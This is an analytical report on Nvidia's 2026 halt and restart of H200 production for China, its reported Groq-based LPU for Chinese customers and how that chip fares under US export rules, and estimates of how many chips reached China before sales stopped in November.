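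Nvidia was already taking large risks on supply. Fortune (2026) reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in one quarter. Nvidia said it had secured enough inventory and capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". The $95.2 billion covers all its products, and the share for H200s is unknown. Nvidia could not cancel some of the orders, so a halt would save money on those only if it could use the parts in another product.

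A simple calculation shows why a shortage of capacity mattered more than the danger of unsold stock. Suppose an H200 sells in China for $27,000 and costs $6,750 to make, and that Nvidia pays the full 25 per cent tariff, another $6,750. Its profit on a sale is $13,500. Suppose also that an H200 it cannot sell in China is worthless and that it pays no tariff on that chip. If *p* is the probability of a sale, the expected profit is:

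13,500*p* − 6,750(1 − *p*) = 20,250*p* − 6,750

This is above zero when *p* is more than one in three, so with spare capacity, making H200s for China would have been a reasonable gamble even at fairly poor odds. But if Nvidia could use the same capacity for a newer chip and be sure of earning $10,000, H200s for China would be the better choice only if *p* were above 83 per cent. If the newer chip earned more than $13,500, H200s for China would be the worse choice even if Nvidia were certain to sell them.

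The figures are illustrative. An unsold H200 would have some value outside China, which lowers the odds Nvidia needed. The comparison also depends on how much capacity the two chips could share, which Nvidia has not published. But in early March Beijing was discouraging purchases and Washington was considering a low limit for each customer, so Nvidia could hardly have counted on an 83 per cent chance of selling large numbers in China.

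In January two people told Reuters that Nvidia was making Chinese customers pay in advance, which could have protected it from much of this risk. According to The Standard, customers had to pay in full when they ordered and could not cancel, ask for a refund or change the configuration. In special cases they could offer commercial insurance or assets as security. Nvidia had asked Chinese customers for advance payment before, but had sometimes accepted a deposit.

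Nvidia denied the report. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company did not ask for money in advance and would never make customers pay for "products that they do not receive". This is hard to reconcile with Reuters' account, in which the customer bore the risk that Beijing would refuse the chips.

The halt fits Nvidia's version slightly better, because a company holding full, non-refundable payment for a million chips would have had a strong reason to keep making them. But Nvidia may have asked for these terms and found that few customers accepted them, since Beijing had told some companies in early January to pause their orders. In either case, Nvidia probably had little Chinese money to pay for further production.

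## The restart announced on 17 March

Twelve days after the *Financial Times* reported the halt, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia was reversing it. He was taking journalists' questions at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference in San Jose, California, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reveals chip sales in China* (2026). Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* quotes him as saying that Nvidia had been "licensed for many customers in China", had purchase orders from many customers and was "in the process of restarting our manufacturing".

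Nvidia's licences and purchase orders did not mean that it had sold an H200 in China. The licences let it ship to named customers, and the orders recorded what customers wanted. Nvidia was "in the process of restarting", which may have meant only that it had begun booking wafers and memory. In the published remarks, Huang did not say how many chips Nvidia would make or when it would deliver them. Two months later Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to 26 April. Caixin was therefore premature when it wrote that the news ended a freeze of about ten months on Nvidia's advanced chip supplies to China.

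Huang had already announced a restart on 6 January, when he said at the CES trade show in Las Vegas that H200s for China were in mass production, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production for Chinese Market on Strong Demand* (2026). The chips were "flowing through the line", according to Reuters, as quoted by LexisNexis. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the same day that the company did not know when Washington would approve its licences. Chinese customs turned the chip away a week later, and no deliveries followed the January announcement. In March Huang again described the supply chain as "fired up".

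Accounts of the press conference differ on when the second restart began. Reuters wrote that it had begun "several weeks ago", which would put it before the *Financial Times* reported the halt on 5 March. But Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia says restarting production of China-bound chips* (2026) and Bloomberg both reported Huang as saying that the situation had changed from two weeks earlier. The second version fits the *Financial Times* report better. Reuters also dated the halt to 2025, perhaps confusing it with the winding down of the H20. Nvidia could still have begun reordering some parts before 5 March.

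### What changed after 5 March

Huang named two changes, licences and orders. An unnamed source told Reuters of a third, approval from Beijing. The evidence for the three changes varies in quality.

| Condition | Before the halt | Reported on 17 March | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licences | One licence, for a small number of H200s | Licences for "many customers" | Company documents for the first licence; Huang for the rest |
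| Chinese approvals | Conditional approvals for four companies | Approvals for many companies | One unnamed source; Huang, speaking to CNBC |
| Customer orders | Companies slow to turn approvals into orders | Orders from "many customers" | Huang; partial support from an unnamed source at a Chinese company |

The US licences are the best documented. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had only one when it spoke to investors on 25 February. In its May filing, Nvidia referred to "licenses" granted from February onwards but did not date the later ones. If Huang was right, Washington cleared most of the customers between 25 February and 17 March, and it may have done so before the halt became public. Officials had not settled how many chips these customers could buy and were still considering a limit of 75,000 per customer, with a total of up to one million.

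The evidence for Beijing's approval is much weaker. Freifeld, in *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia's H200 AI chip sales, source says*, relied on one person. Huang's remark to CNBC is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's May filing, which repeated the annual report's statement that the company could not deliver a competitive data-centre product for China that both governments would approve. The filing is better evidence than the remark because Nvidia checked it for shareholders and issued it two months later, when it knew more.

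The main evidence for the orders is Huang's statement. The unnamed source at a Chinese company partly supports it, since Nvidia had at least invited that company to order.

Nvidia warns investors that customers may cancel or defer orders, and something like this seems to have happened in the spring. On 14 May Reuters reported that deals had stalled because Chinese companies "pulled back after guidance from Beijing". One source said that changes on the US side had partly caused the shift, but it was unclear what those changes were. Another said that the Chinese government was searching for foreign dependencies in important technology after issuing two regulations on supply-chain security. The chips' detour through the United States had also made Beijing worry about tampering.

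### Whether US licences caused the restart

Many reports attributed the restart to the US licences. Caixin summarised that Nvidia had obtained a US licence and restarted production to meet demand. Reuters explained more fully that both licences and orders had led to the restart.

The February licence alone cannot explain the restart, because Nvidia already had that licence when it stopped production. Plausibly, the first licence was too small to justify a production run, but the later ones were large enough. At the proposed limit of 75,000 chips per customer, Nvidia's stock of about 250,000 H200s could have fully supplied only three customers, so licences for "many customers" could have given it a reason to make more.

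But those customers also had to place orders. The Standard's *Nvidia gets Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales*, a Reuters report, describes Beijing's hesitation as the main barrier to shipments. Companies that officials had told to avoid the H200 had little reason to commit money to it, whatever Washington allowed. The next two months support this view, since by mid-May Nvidia had still not delivered a chip to any of the companies the US had cleared.

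Beijing's conditional approvals in January had not been enough to bring in the orders either. The immediate cause of the restart was therefore most likely the orders that arrived in March, which required US licences for more buyers and some signal from Beijing that they could go ahead. It is uncertain how much Beijing had permitted. Permission to place an order would have been enough to restart production, even if officials had not decided whether to let the chips into the country.

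### The draft rule withdrawn on 13 March

On Friday 13 March, four days before Huang spoke, the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on AI chip exports. The timing makes the withdrawal look like a possible cause of the restart. Freifeld reported that the department had sent the draft, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to other agencies in late February. It was meant to replace a January 2025 Biden-era regulation on global access to AI chips.

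The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Under a version that Reuters saw, foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed government-to-government assurances. For 200,000 chips or more, the department was considering requiring the buyer's country to invest in US data centres or give security guarantees.

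The rules for China stayed the same when the department withdrew this draft. Nvidia still needed a licence to send H200s there, under the terms for case-by-case review that BIS had set in January. A US official said the text had only ever been a draft. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to pursue AI supremacy while protecting national security.

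Any indirect effect of the withdrawal would probably have hindered the restart. Without a global permit system, Nvidia could sell more easily to countries that did not already need licences, and those buyers would compete with China for Nvidia's production capacity. The withdrawal may have improved Nvidia's general outlook, but there is no evidence that it led the company to make more H200s.

### When new chips could be ready

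A restarted production line takes months to produce finished chips. TSMC takes about three months to process a wafer, and the dies then need packaging and testing. H200s for China also have to pass through a US laboratory. The table uses an assumed figure of six weeks for everything after the wafers are finished, but a memory shortage could make that much longer.

| Starting point | Wafers finished | Chips ready to leave the United States |
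|---|---|---|
| Wafers started in late February | Late May | Early July |
| Wafers started on 17 March | Mid-June | End of July |
| Three months to reassign capacity, then wafers started | Mid-September | End of October |

The first row applies if Reuters was right that the restart had begun some weeks earlier. Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia could reassign or expand capacity within about three months, and the third row assumes this took the full three months. If Nvidia had dies or part-processed wafers left over from before the halt, it might have beaten all these dates.

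Nvidia was also starting from a low level because it had largely wound down Hopper production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). LexisNexis reports that before Beijing had approved any purchases, Nvidia told Chinese clients it would open orders for new H200 capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Most chips from those orders would have arrived in the second half of the year.

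Nvidia could fill the first orders from stock, so the earliest deliveries did not depend on the restart. With a licence, a laboratory certificate and Beijing's consent, chips already in a warehouse could have reached a customer within weeks. New production mattered for later orders. To sell the full one million chips that US officials were considering, Nvidia would have to make about 750,000 more, which would take at least 11,900 wafers at 63 dies each.

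Huang did not explain where the capacity would come from, although the *Financial Times* had reported that Nvidia was moving it to Vera Rubin. The restart does not seem to have set back the new platform. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May, Kress said that Vera Rubin was on track to begin production shipments in the third fiscal quarter, which started in late July. Huang expected its supply to be short "throughout the entire life of Vera Rubin". Nvidia may have restarted H200 production on a small scale, or mainly used older 4-nanometre lines that could not make Rubin's dies.

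Nvidia's accounts do not show which. Its inventory rose from $21.4 billion to $25.8 billion in the quarter to 26 April, but the company does not list H200s separately and was preparing to launch Vera Rubin at the same time.

### Why Nvidia still forecast no revenue from China

Nvidia did not add Chinese sales to its forecasts when Huang announced the restart. Its guidance for the quarter to 26 April remained $78 billion, with no data-centre computing revenue from China. On 16 March, Huang had predicted more than $1 trillion in revenue through 2027, and Reuters reported that this figure also excluded H200 sales to China.

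The second omission is not very informative, because the $1 trillion covers only Blackwell and Rubin systems, as Axios reported, and would exclude a Hopper chip wherever Nvidia sold it. Chinese sales would also have added little to the total. One million H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, less than 3 per cent of it.

On 20 May Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter to 26 April, well above its guidance even without China. For the next quarter it forecast $91 billion, plus or minus 2 per cent, again assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Kress told investors this was "consistent with last quarter", because the H200 licences had not yet produced any revenue and Chinese imports remained uncertain. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) also reported that Beijing had not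 yet formally approved imports.

Revenue from the restarted production would come in a later quarter. When Huang spoke, the first fiscal quarter had 40 days left, too few to turn a new wafer into a finished chip. The second quarter ended on 26 July, and in the table above, only wafers started in February would have become finished chips by then. Any Chinese sales before late July would therefore have come almost entirely from stock, and they depended on Beijing's approval.

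Nvidia also has to decide on production long before it can be confident of a sale. Under the assumptions used earlier for the halt, an H200 for China earns $13,500 if Nvidia sells it and loses $6,750 if it does not. Suppose that Nvidia puts the chance of a sale at 40 per cent:

0.4 × $13,500 − 0.6 × $6,750 = $1,350

With spare capacity, Nvidia would gain on average by making the chip, even though the chip would probably go unsold. A forecast of the most likely revenue from it would still be zero.

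Nvidia also had reason to leave Chinese sales out of its forecast, because Beijing could block them and Nvidia could then miss the forecast over a decision it did not control. Any sales that did go ahead would be a pleasant surprise for investors. The 2 per cent margin in the May forecast was $1.82 billion, equal to about 67,000 H200s at $27,000 each, so Nvidia could have sold a fair number in China without exceeding its own range.

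## The reported Groq-based chip for China

On 17 March, the day Huang announced the H200 restart, Reuters reported that Nvidia was also preparing a version of its new inference chips for China. These chips use technology from the chip start-up Groq, which calls its design a language processing unit (LPU). Huang reportedly dismissed the story two days later, but similar claims appeared in August and Nvidia denied them again.

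### The report and Huang's reply

Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips that it could sell in China. Only one of them gave further details, saying that the chips were not downgraded or made specifically for the Chinese market, that the new variant could be adapted to work with other systems, and that it should be available in May. Nvidia did not immediately respond to Reuters.

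Nvidia would most likely leave the chip unchanged and adapt what surrounded it, which would explain how a "version" for China could use a chip that was not made for China. Nvidia had designed its new Groq products to work alongside Vera Rubin, which it is not allowed to sell in China, so a Chinese customer would need software that let the LPU work with a different processor.

Huang called the story "totally false" on 19 March, according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). The update quotes only those two words, so it is unclear which claims he meant. Taken literally, the phrase covers every claim in the story, including the central one that Nvidia was preparing to sell Groq chips in China. But Huang may have been objecting only to the idea of a special Chinese model, which one of Reuters' sources had also ruled out.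 Reuters repeated the story's central claim in an article in August.

The May date was doubtful in any case. On 16 March Huang told the GTC audience that Samsung was manufacturing the Groq 3, the first LPU sold under Nvidia's name, and that the chip would ship in the second half of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang Announces "Samsung Foundry to Manufacture 'Groq 3'"* (2026). To meet a May date, Nvidia would have had to supply China before its other customers.

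### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia and Groq announced their agreement on 24 December 2025. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for inference chips and hired many of its key staff, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Ross had earlier worked on Google's AI chips. Groq remains a separate company and may license the same technology to others, because Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive.

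Reuters put the price of the Groq deal at $17 billion. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, citing news reports from December, gave $20 billion in a 19 March letter to Huang (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Tom's Hardware gives $14 billion without explaining the figure. Nvidia's annual report supports Reuters's figure. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion, including interest, due within a year.

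The senators argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" and seemed to have arranged the deal to avoid an antitrust review. In their view, the non-exclusive licence would be worth much less to other companies now that Groq's leading engineers worked for Nvidia. They also pointed out that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's, and that those talks ended after the deal.

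Nvidia's accounts give the senators some support. The company assigned only $2.5 billion of the price to Groq's technology and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot attribute to identifiable assets. Under US accounting rules, a buyer records goodwill when it acquires a business, not when it buys a licence. This accounting treatment does not settle the antitrust question, which depends on the deal's effect on competition.

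### How an LPU generates text

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text. Nvidia's GPUs keep a model's weights in stacks of DRAM beside the processor, while an LPU keeps them in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the processor die. SRAM is much faster, but it takes up so much space that a chip can hold very little of it.

The table compares the H200 with the Groq 3, using the specifications that Nvidia published in March. The last three rows are calculations.

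| | H200 | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 computing power (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 1,200 |
| Main memory | 141 GB of DRAM | 0.5 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 29 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds |
| Chips needed to hold a 70 GB model | 1 | 140 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,832 | 9,600 |

The Groq 3 has about 31 times the H200's memory bandwidth but less than 1 per cent of its memory capacity. Running one model therefore takes many LPUs, and the speed depends on how the model is divided among them.

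A language model consists of layers that process each token one after another. Suppose that a 70-gigabyte model is spread over 140 LPUs and that each chip holds its own part of the sequence. The chips work in turn, so the time to read the weights for one token is the same as if a single chip had read them all:

70 GB ÷ 150 TB/s = 0.47 milliseconds, or about 2,100 tokens a second

One H200 could generate at most about 69 tokens a second with the same model. The LPUs can go faster still if they split each layer between them, because many chips then read their share of the weights at the same time. If all 140 did so perfectly, reading the weights would take 3.3 microseconds per token, which implies 300,000 tokens a second. No real system gets close to that speed, because the chips also have to combine their partial results after each step, and that communication becomes the main source of delay.

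Groq schedules every operation in advance. In a GPU, circuits on the chip select the next operation during the run. Groq's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, instead fixes the exact clock cycle of every calculation and every transfer between chips before the run begins. This works because each step takes a predictable time. For instance, the LPU has no caches, so a read is never delayed by data missing from a cache (StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know*).

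The fixed schedule matters most when a system serves few users at once. The partial results are then tiny, and most of the delay comes from setting up each transfer, which involves choosing a link, synchronising the two ends and resolving conflicts with other traffic. With a schedule, an LPU sends data on the cycle when the data is ready, and the receiving chip uses it on the cycle when it arrives. Nvidia explained in August that an LPU also sends results in 320-byte pieces as it calculates them, instead of finishing a whole matrix first.

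Nvidia sells the Groq 3 in a rack of 256 chips called the LPX. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested one in an Nvidia data centre, running Google's Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights. The rack generated a median of 3,431 tokens a second with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, and 3,382 with a prompt of 10,000. Eight H200s that split the work of reading the model's weights perfectly could produce at most about 1,240 tokens a second for one user, assuming one byte per weight and no shortcuts. The comparison favours the LPX because it uses 32 times as many chips.

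The LPX can generate a 5,000-token answer in about 1.5 seconds. This speed is useful for AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times during one task. But total throughput efficiency falls as LPUs take over more of the work, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report on an Nvidia talk. GPUs remain the better choice when an operator wants as many tokens as possible and users can wait.

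### The pairing with Vera Rubin

An LPX rack holds only 128 gigabytes in SRAM. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights, such as China's Kimi K2.5, would need 2,000 LPUs, or nearly eight racks. At four bits per weight, it would need half as many. The chips would also have to store the users' conversations. Nvidia therefore sells the LPX as an addition to its Vera Rubin system of 72 GPUs, which has much more memory, and offers several ways to divide the work between the two.

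In the simplest, the Rubin GPUs process the user's question (prefill) and pass the result to the LPUs, which generate the whole answer.

The two kinds of chip can also share the work within each layer. The GPUs handle attention, the step in which the model uses earlier parts of the conversation, because it requires a lot of memory. The LPUs run the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. The chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which is difficult because GPUs do not follow the LPUs' fixed schedule. ServeTheHome describes an additional programmable chip that connects the two.

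Another method is speculative decoding. The LPUs run a small model that quickly predicts the next few tokens, and the GPUs run a large model that checks those predictions all at once. When the predictions are right, the system produces several tokens in about the time it would otherwise take to produce one.

Speculative decoding would probably be the easiest of these to adapt for China, since only the guessed tokens have to pass between the LPUs and the other processor. Splitting each layer would require much closer coordination with a chip that Nvidia had not designed for the purpose. The other processor could have been the H200, but Reuters did not name one.

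Nvidia's best-known claim for the LPX is that it could deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of an earlier Blackwell system. That figure is a projection for LPUs working with Rubin GPUs on a very large model, so it gives little indication of how well an LPU would perform with the older or slower processors available in China.

### The Groq 3 under US export rules

The following analysis applies the January rule to Nvidia's published specifications. It is not a ruling by BIS.

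Nvidia lists 9.6 quadrillion FP8 operations a second for a tray of eight LPUs, or 1,200 trillion for each chip. Multiplying by eight bits gives the chip's TPP, the US measure of computing power:

1,200 × 8 = 9,600

Nvidia's figure for the whole rack works out slightly higher, at about 9,840 per chip, presumably because of rounding. Either way, the Groq 3 is well above 4,800, the level at which every data-centre chip needs a licence for China. Even Groq's original chip, made on a much older 14-nanometre process, was above that level. Groq (2024) lists it at up to 750 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 6,000.

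Nvidia would therefore need a licence to ship the Groq 3 to China, but the chip meets the performance limits for case-by-case review. Its TPP is less than half the limit of 21,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second hardly affects the chip, because it covers only bandwidth between the chip and DRAM. An LPU reads its memory at 150,000 gigabytes a second, 23 times the limit, but that memory is SRAM and does not count. Each LPX tray also has up to 384 gigabytes of DRAM, which the LPUs reach through other components. Nvidia does not publish the bandwidth of that connection, but all the links between one LPU and its neighbours total only 2,500 gigabytes a second. Even if BIS counted all of those links as connections to DRAM, the chip would be well below the limit.

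| Condition | Limit | Groq 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | About 9,600 | Meets it |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Below 6,500 GB/s | Probably below 2,500 GB/s | Meets it |
| On sale in the United States when the rule came out (in the rule's summary only) | 15 January 2026 | Announced in March | Does not meet it |
| Exports to China | Half of US shipments | No known US shipments in March | None allowed at first |

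This looks like a gap in the rule. Memory bandwidth matters mainly for generating text, and BIS left out SRAM, the fastest type of memory for that task. A limit covering SRAM would have been awkward to write, though, because GPUs also contain small amounts of very fast SRAM. The LPU's tiny memory is itself a restriction, as a buyer needs 140 licensed chips to hold a model that fits on one H200. It also makes the LPU a poor choice for training large models, which takes far more memory. How much the gap matters depends on whether the US government is more worried about the speed of Chinese AI services or the total computing power available to Chinese developers.

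The requirement that the chip already be on sale appears only in the rule's summary, and the amended regulations would normally take precedence. If BIS applied the requirement anyway, the Groq 3 would not qualify for case-by-case review, because Nvidia announced the chip two months too late.

The 50 per cent cap was a firmer obstacle. Under the January rule, Nvidia could send China 128 chips for every LPX rack of 256 it had shipped to users in the United States. To send the 2,000 chips needed for a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, it would first have to deliver 4,000 in the United States, or nearly 16 racks. In March it could apparently send none. Nvidia could not have met the Reuters source's date unless US customers received the chip by May.

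Nvidia announced on 24 August that the LPX was in full production and that Nebius was the first AI cloud company to adopt it (Nvidia). Nebius is based in the Netherlands, and only the chips it installed in the United States would count towards the cap. Sales to US customers in the autumn could have given Nvidia a small allowance for China by the end of the year.

The LPU would also have been easier to export than the H200 because Samsung makes it, so it does not compete with Nvidia's GPUs for capacity at TSMC, and because it does not need the scarce high-bandwidth memory that those GPUs use. Nvidia would still have had to certify that the orders were not taking Samsung capacity from US users of comparable chips.

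The LPU also falls outside the 25 per cent tariff as Trump wrote it, because its TPP is below 14,000, where the lower of the tariff's two bands starts. Nvidia would therefore have owed no tariff on LPUs for China.

### Chinese rivals and Beijing's preference

Nvidia faced more competition in inference than in training. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, names Baidu, Huawei and Cambricon as Chinese makers of inference chips. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, is best known for the M100, which it designed for large-scale inference. In January Baidu announced plans to list the unit in Hong Kong.

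These chips may not compete directly with the LPU, whose main attraction is how quickly it answers individual users. In the Artificial Analysis test, the LPX was about four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Nvidia did not name that alternative, but ServeTheHome thought it was a system from Cerebras, another US company. The test does not show how a Chinese chip would have performed.

Beijing was probably a bigger obstacle than the competition. It reportedly wanted companies to favour domestic processors for inference, and the LPU is purely an inference chip, so a buyer could not have justified one by pointing to a shortage of training chips. A company might have argued that no Chinese chip was as fast, but nothing indicates that officials would have accepted this.

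### What became of the chip

In June, three sources told Reuters that Nvidia was taking orders from Chinese companies for Vera, its central processor for AI data centres, and that deliveries could begin as early as August (ARY News' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026)). Vera is a general-purpose processor and does not do the work of an LPU.

On 20 August The Information reported that Nvidia planned to start shipping small batches of an LPU to Chinese customers by the end of the year. Two Nvidia employees told the publication that several customers had already ordered it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, the chip was a variant of the Groq 3 with unchanged silicon, and Nvidia had rewritten the software that divides work between the LPU and the GPU so that the LPU could run alongside processors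 available in China. It was unclear whether Beijing would allow the orders.

The Information's sources said that the chip already complied with US export rules. On the figures above, its TPP is twice the level at which a licence is required, so they can only have meant that it was within the limits for case-by-case review.

Nvidia denied the report the same day. A spokesperson called it "incorrect" and said Nvidia was not selling LPUs in China "today" and had "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End*.

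Tom's Hardware pointed out that the spokesperson's statement was narrower than Huang's denial in March. Nvidia could truthfully say that it had no sales "today" while holding orders for later delivery, and that it had no "China-specific" product if it planned to sell the standard chip with different software, as both reports had described. However, the spokesperson called the reporting incorrect without saying which parts, if any, were right.

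Reuters and The Information both reported the most important technical point, that Nvidia would keep the chip and adapt it to work without Vera Rubin. This makes it fairly likely that people at Nvidia were at least working on such a product, although the two outlets may have shared a source. The evidence that Nvidia had committed to selling the chip is weaker, because it comes from unnamed employees and the company denied it.

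There is no public evidence that the United States licensed an LPU for China or that Nvidia delivered one. In November, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This made a launch by the end of 2026 much less likely.

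## How many chips reached China, and the stop in November

By mid-May 2026 Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to China. Between then and late October it sold at least $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, and on 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping these products. The available figures come from a US official, Nvidia's accounts and unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Most are fairly consistent with each other, but Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, several times as many as Nvidia's revenue would account for.

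### The first deliveries

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first official word of deliveries on 14 July, when he testified that exports had been minimal. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as saying at the hearing, "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial." He was describing shipments under licences for "H200s and equivalents", which presumably include AMD's comparable chip. According to Quaggin, the statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so if Kessler was right, Hong Kong held no large stock of licensed H200s in mid-July.

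Nvidia's second fiscal quarter ended twelve days later. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, said that H200 shipments to customers based in China came to less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue. Nvidia (2026) put that revenue at $89.0 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. The word "trivial" suggests a much smaller sum, unless Nvidia shipped a great many chips in the last twelve days of the quarter.

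The *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by 18 August. Reuters relayed the figure without confirming it independently. At $27,000 each, the price reported for Chinese orders in December 2025, the 20,000 chips would have cost $540 million. That is 0.6 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to July, so it would be within Kress's limit even if Nvidia had recorded all the sales by then. Some of the revenue probably belongs to the following quarter, since the companies had received the chips "in recent weeks".

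### The quarter to 25 October

Sales then rose sharply. Kress said on the November earnings call that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). That was 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter.

The Chinese sales were a small share of Nvidia's revenue but exceeded the margin of error in its forecast. In August the company had predicted total revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2 per cent ($2.16 billion), with no data-centre computing sales to China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, which was $7.8 billion above the midpoint of the forecast, and China accounted for $2.4 billion of that difference.

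The $2.4 billion was also the first large sum that Nvidia had earned from China under the Trump administration's licences. The H20 licences of August 2025 had brought in only about $60 million. But $2.4 billion was less than a twentieth of the roughly $54 billion of H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by December 2025.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia has not published how many H200s it sold to China. Dividing the revenue by a price would give an estimate, but the sources list several prices from different points in the supply chain.

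The December 2025 price of $27,000 is the closest to what Nvidia would receive. A second price comes from the mainland resale market, where the asking price of an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year to 6 million yuan. The earlier price was therefore about 2 million yuan, or 250,000 yuan per chip. That is about $37,500 at 6.67 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by Caixin's conversion of Nvidia's $2.4 billion to about 16 billion yuan. This price includes the rest of the server and the seller's profit, so Nvidia probably received less.

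Two prices from October 2026 are much higher. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result of 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,600. The asking price for servers that month works out at about $112,500 per chip, though EconoTimes notes that no one had confirmed a sale. Neither price is a good guide to Nvidia's revenue, because dealers charge more when a product is scarce and keep the difference.

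The two lower prices give a reasonable range:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

$2.4 billion ÷ $37,500 = 64,000 chips

The table applies the same prices to each quarter since the US approved the first licences.

| Quarter ended | Sales to China | Share of data-centre revenue | Chips at $27,000 | Chips at $37,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 26 July | Below $890 million | Below 1% | Below 33,000 | Below 24,000 |
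| 25 October | $2.4 billion | 2.2% | 89,000 | 64,000 |

All the chip counts are estimates. They put Nvidia's H200 sales to China by late October at between 64,000 and 122,000. The total is at the low end if the higher price is right and Nvidia sold almost none before 26 July, and at the high end if the lower price is right and sales were just under Kress's limit.

The true number could lie outside this range. Nvidia sold fewer chips for the same money if it passed on some of the sharp rise in memory prices during 2026 to its Chinese customers, or if the $2.4 billion includes networking equipment or other parts. But Kress spoke in August of "Hopper 200 products" and in November of "licensed Hopper data centre products", which could include the H20. At about $12,000 each, H20s would raise the count. Large H20 sales are unlikely, though, because Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip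 by the end of 2025.

### Comparing sales with deliveries

One person told Reuters that by early November several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Reuters did not say how many companies. Four to six companies would mean 40,000 to 60,000 chips on the mainland, which is below the sales estimate or close to its lower end.

Any remaining chips that Nvidia had sold could have been in Hong Kong, where Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of them. Some may have gone to smaller mainland buyers that reporters did not hear about. Chips that arrived through intermediaries would not necessarily appear in Nvidia's licensed sales, since a dealer could have bought them from an owner in another country.

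Sales were also low compared with what Washington had allowed. Even 122,000 H200s would be only 14 per cent of the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved by May. Beijing's import limits restricted sales far more than the US ceilings did.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November AsiaOne carried Reuters' report that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Reuters attributed the number to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government and the Chinese companies that Reuters contacted did not respond.

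Nvidia cannot have sold 600,000 H200s to China. At $27,000 each, they would have brought in $16.2 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from China in the two quarters was less than $3.3 billion. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is under $5,500 each, less than the roughly $6,750 an H200 probably costs to make. At $27,000 each, that revenue would cover at most 122,000 chips, so even if every H200 Nvidia had sold to China were still in Hong Kong, at least 478,000 would remain unexplained.

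Under US accounting rules, a company records a sale when control of the goods passes to the customer. Depending on the contract, that can happen when the goods leave the seller's warehouse or when they reach the buyer. A company can also place goods with a distributor on consignment, in which case it still owns them and records no revenue until the distributor sells them. Hong Kong warehouses could therefore have held hundreds of thousands of H200s that still belonged to Nvidia.

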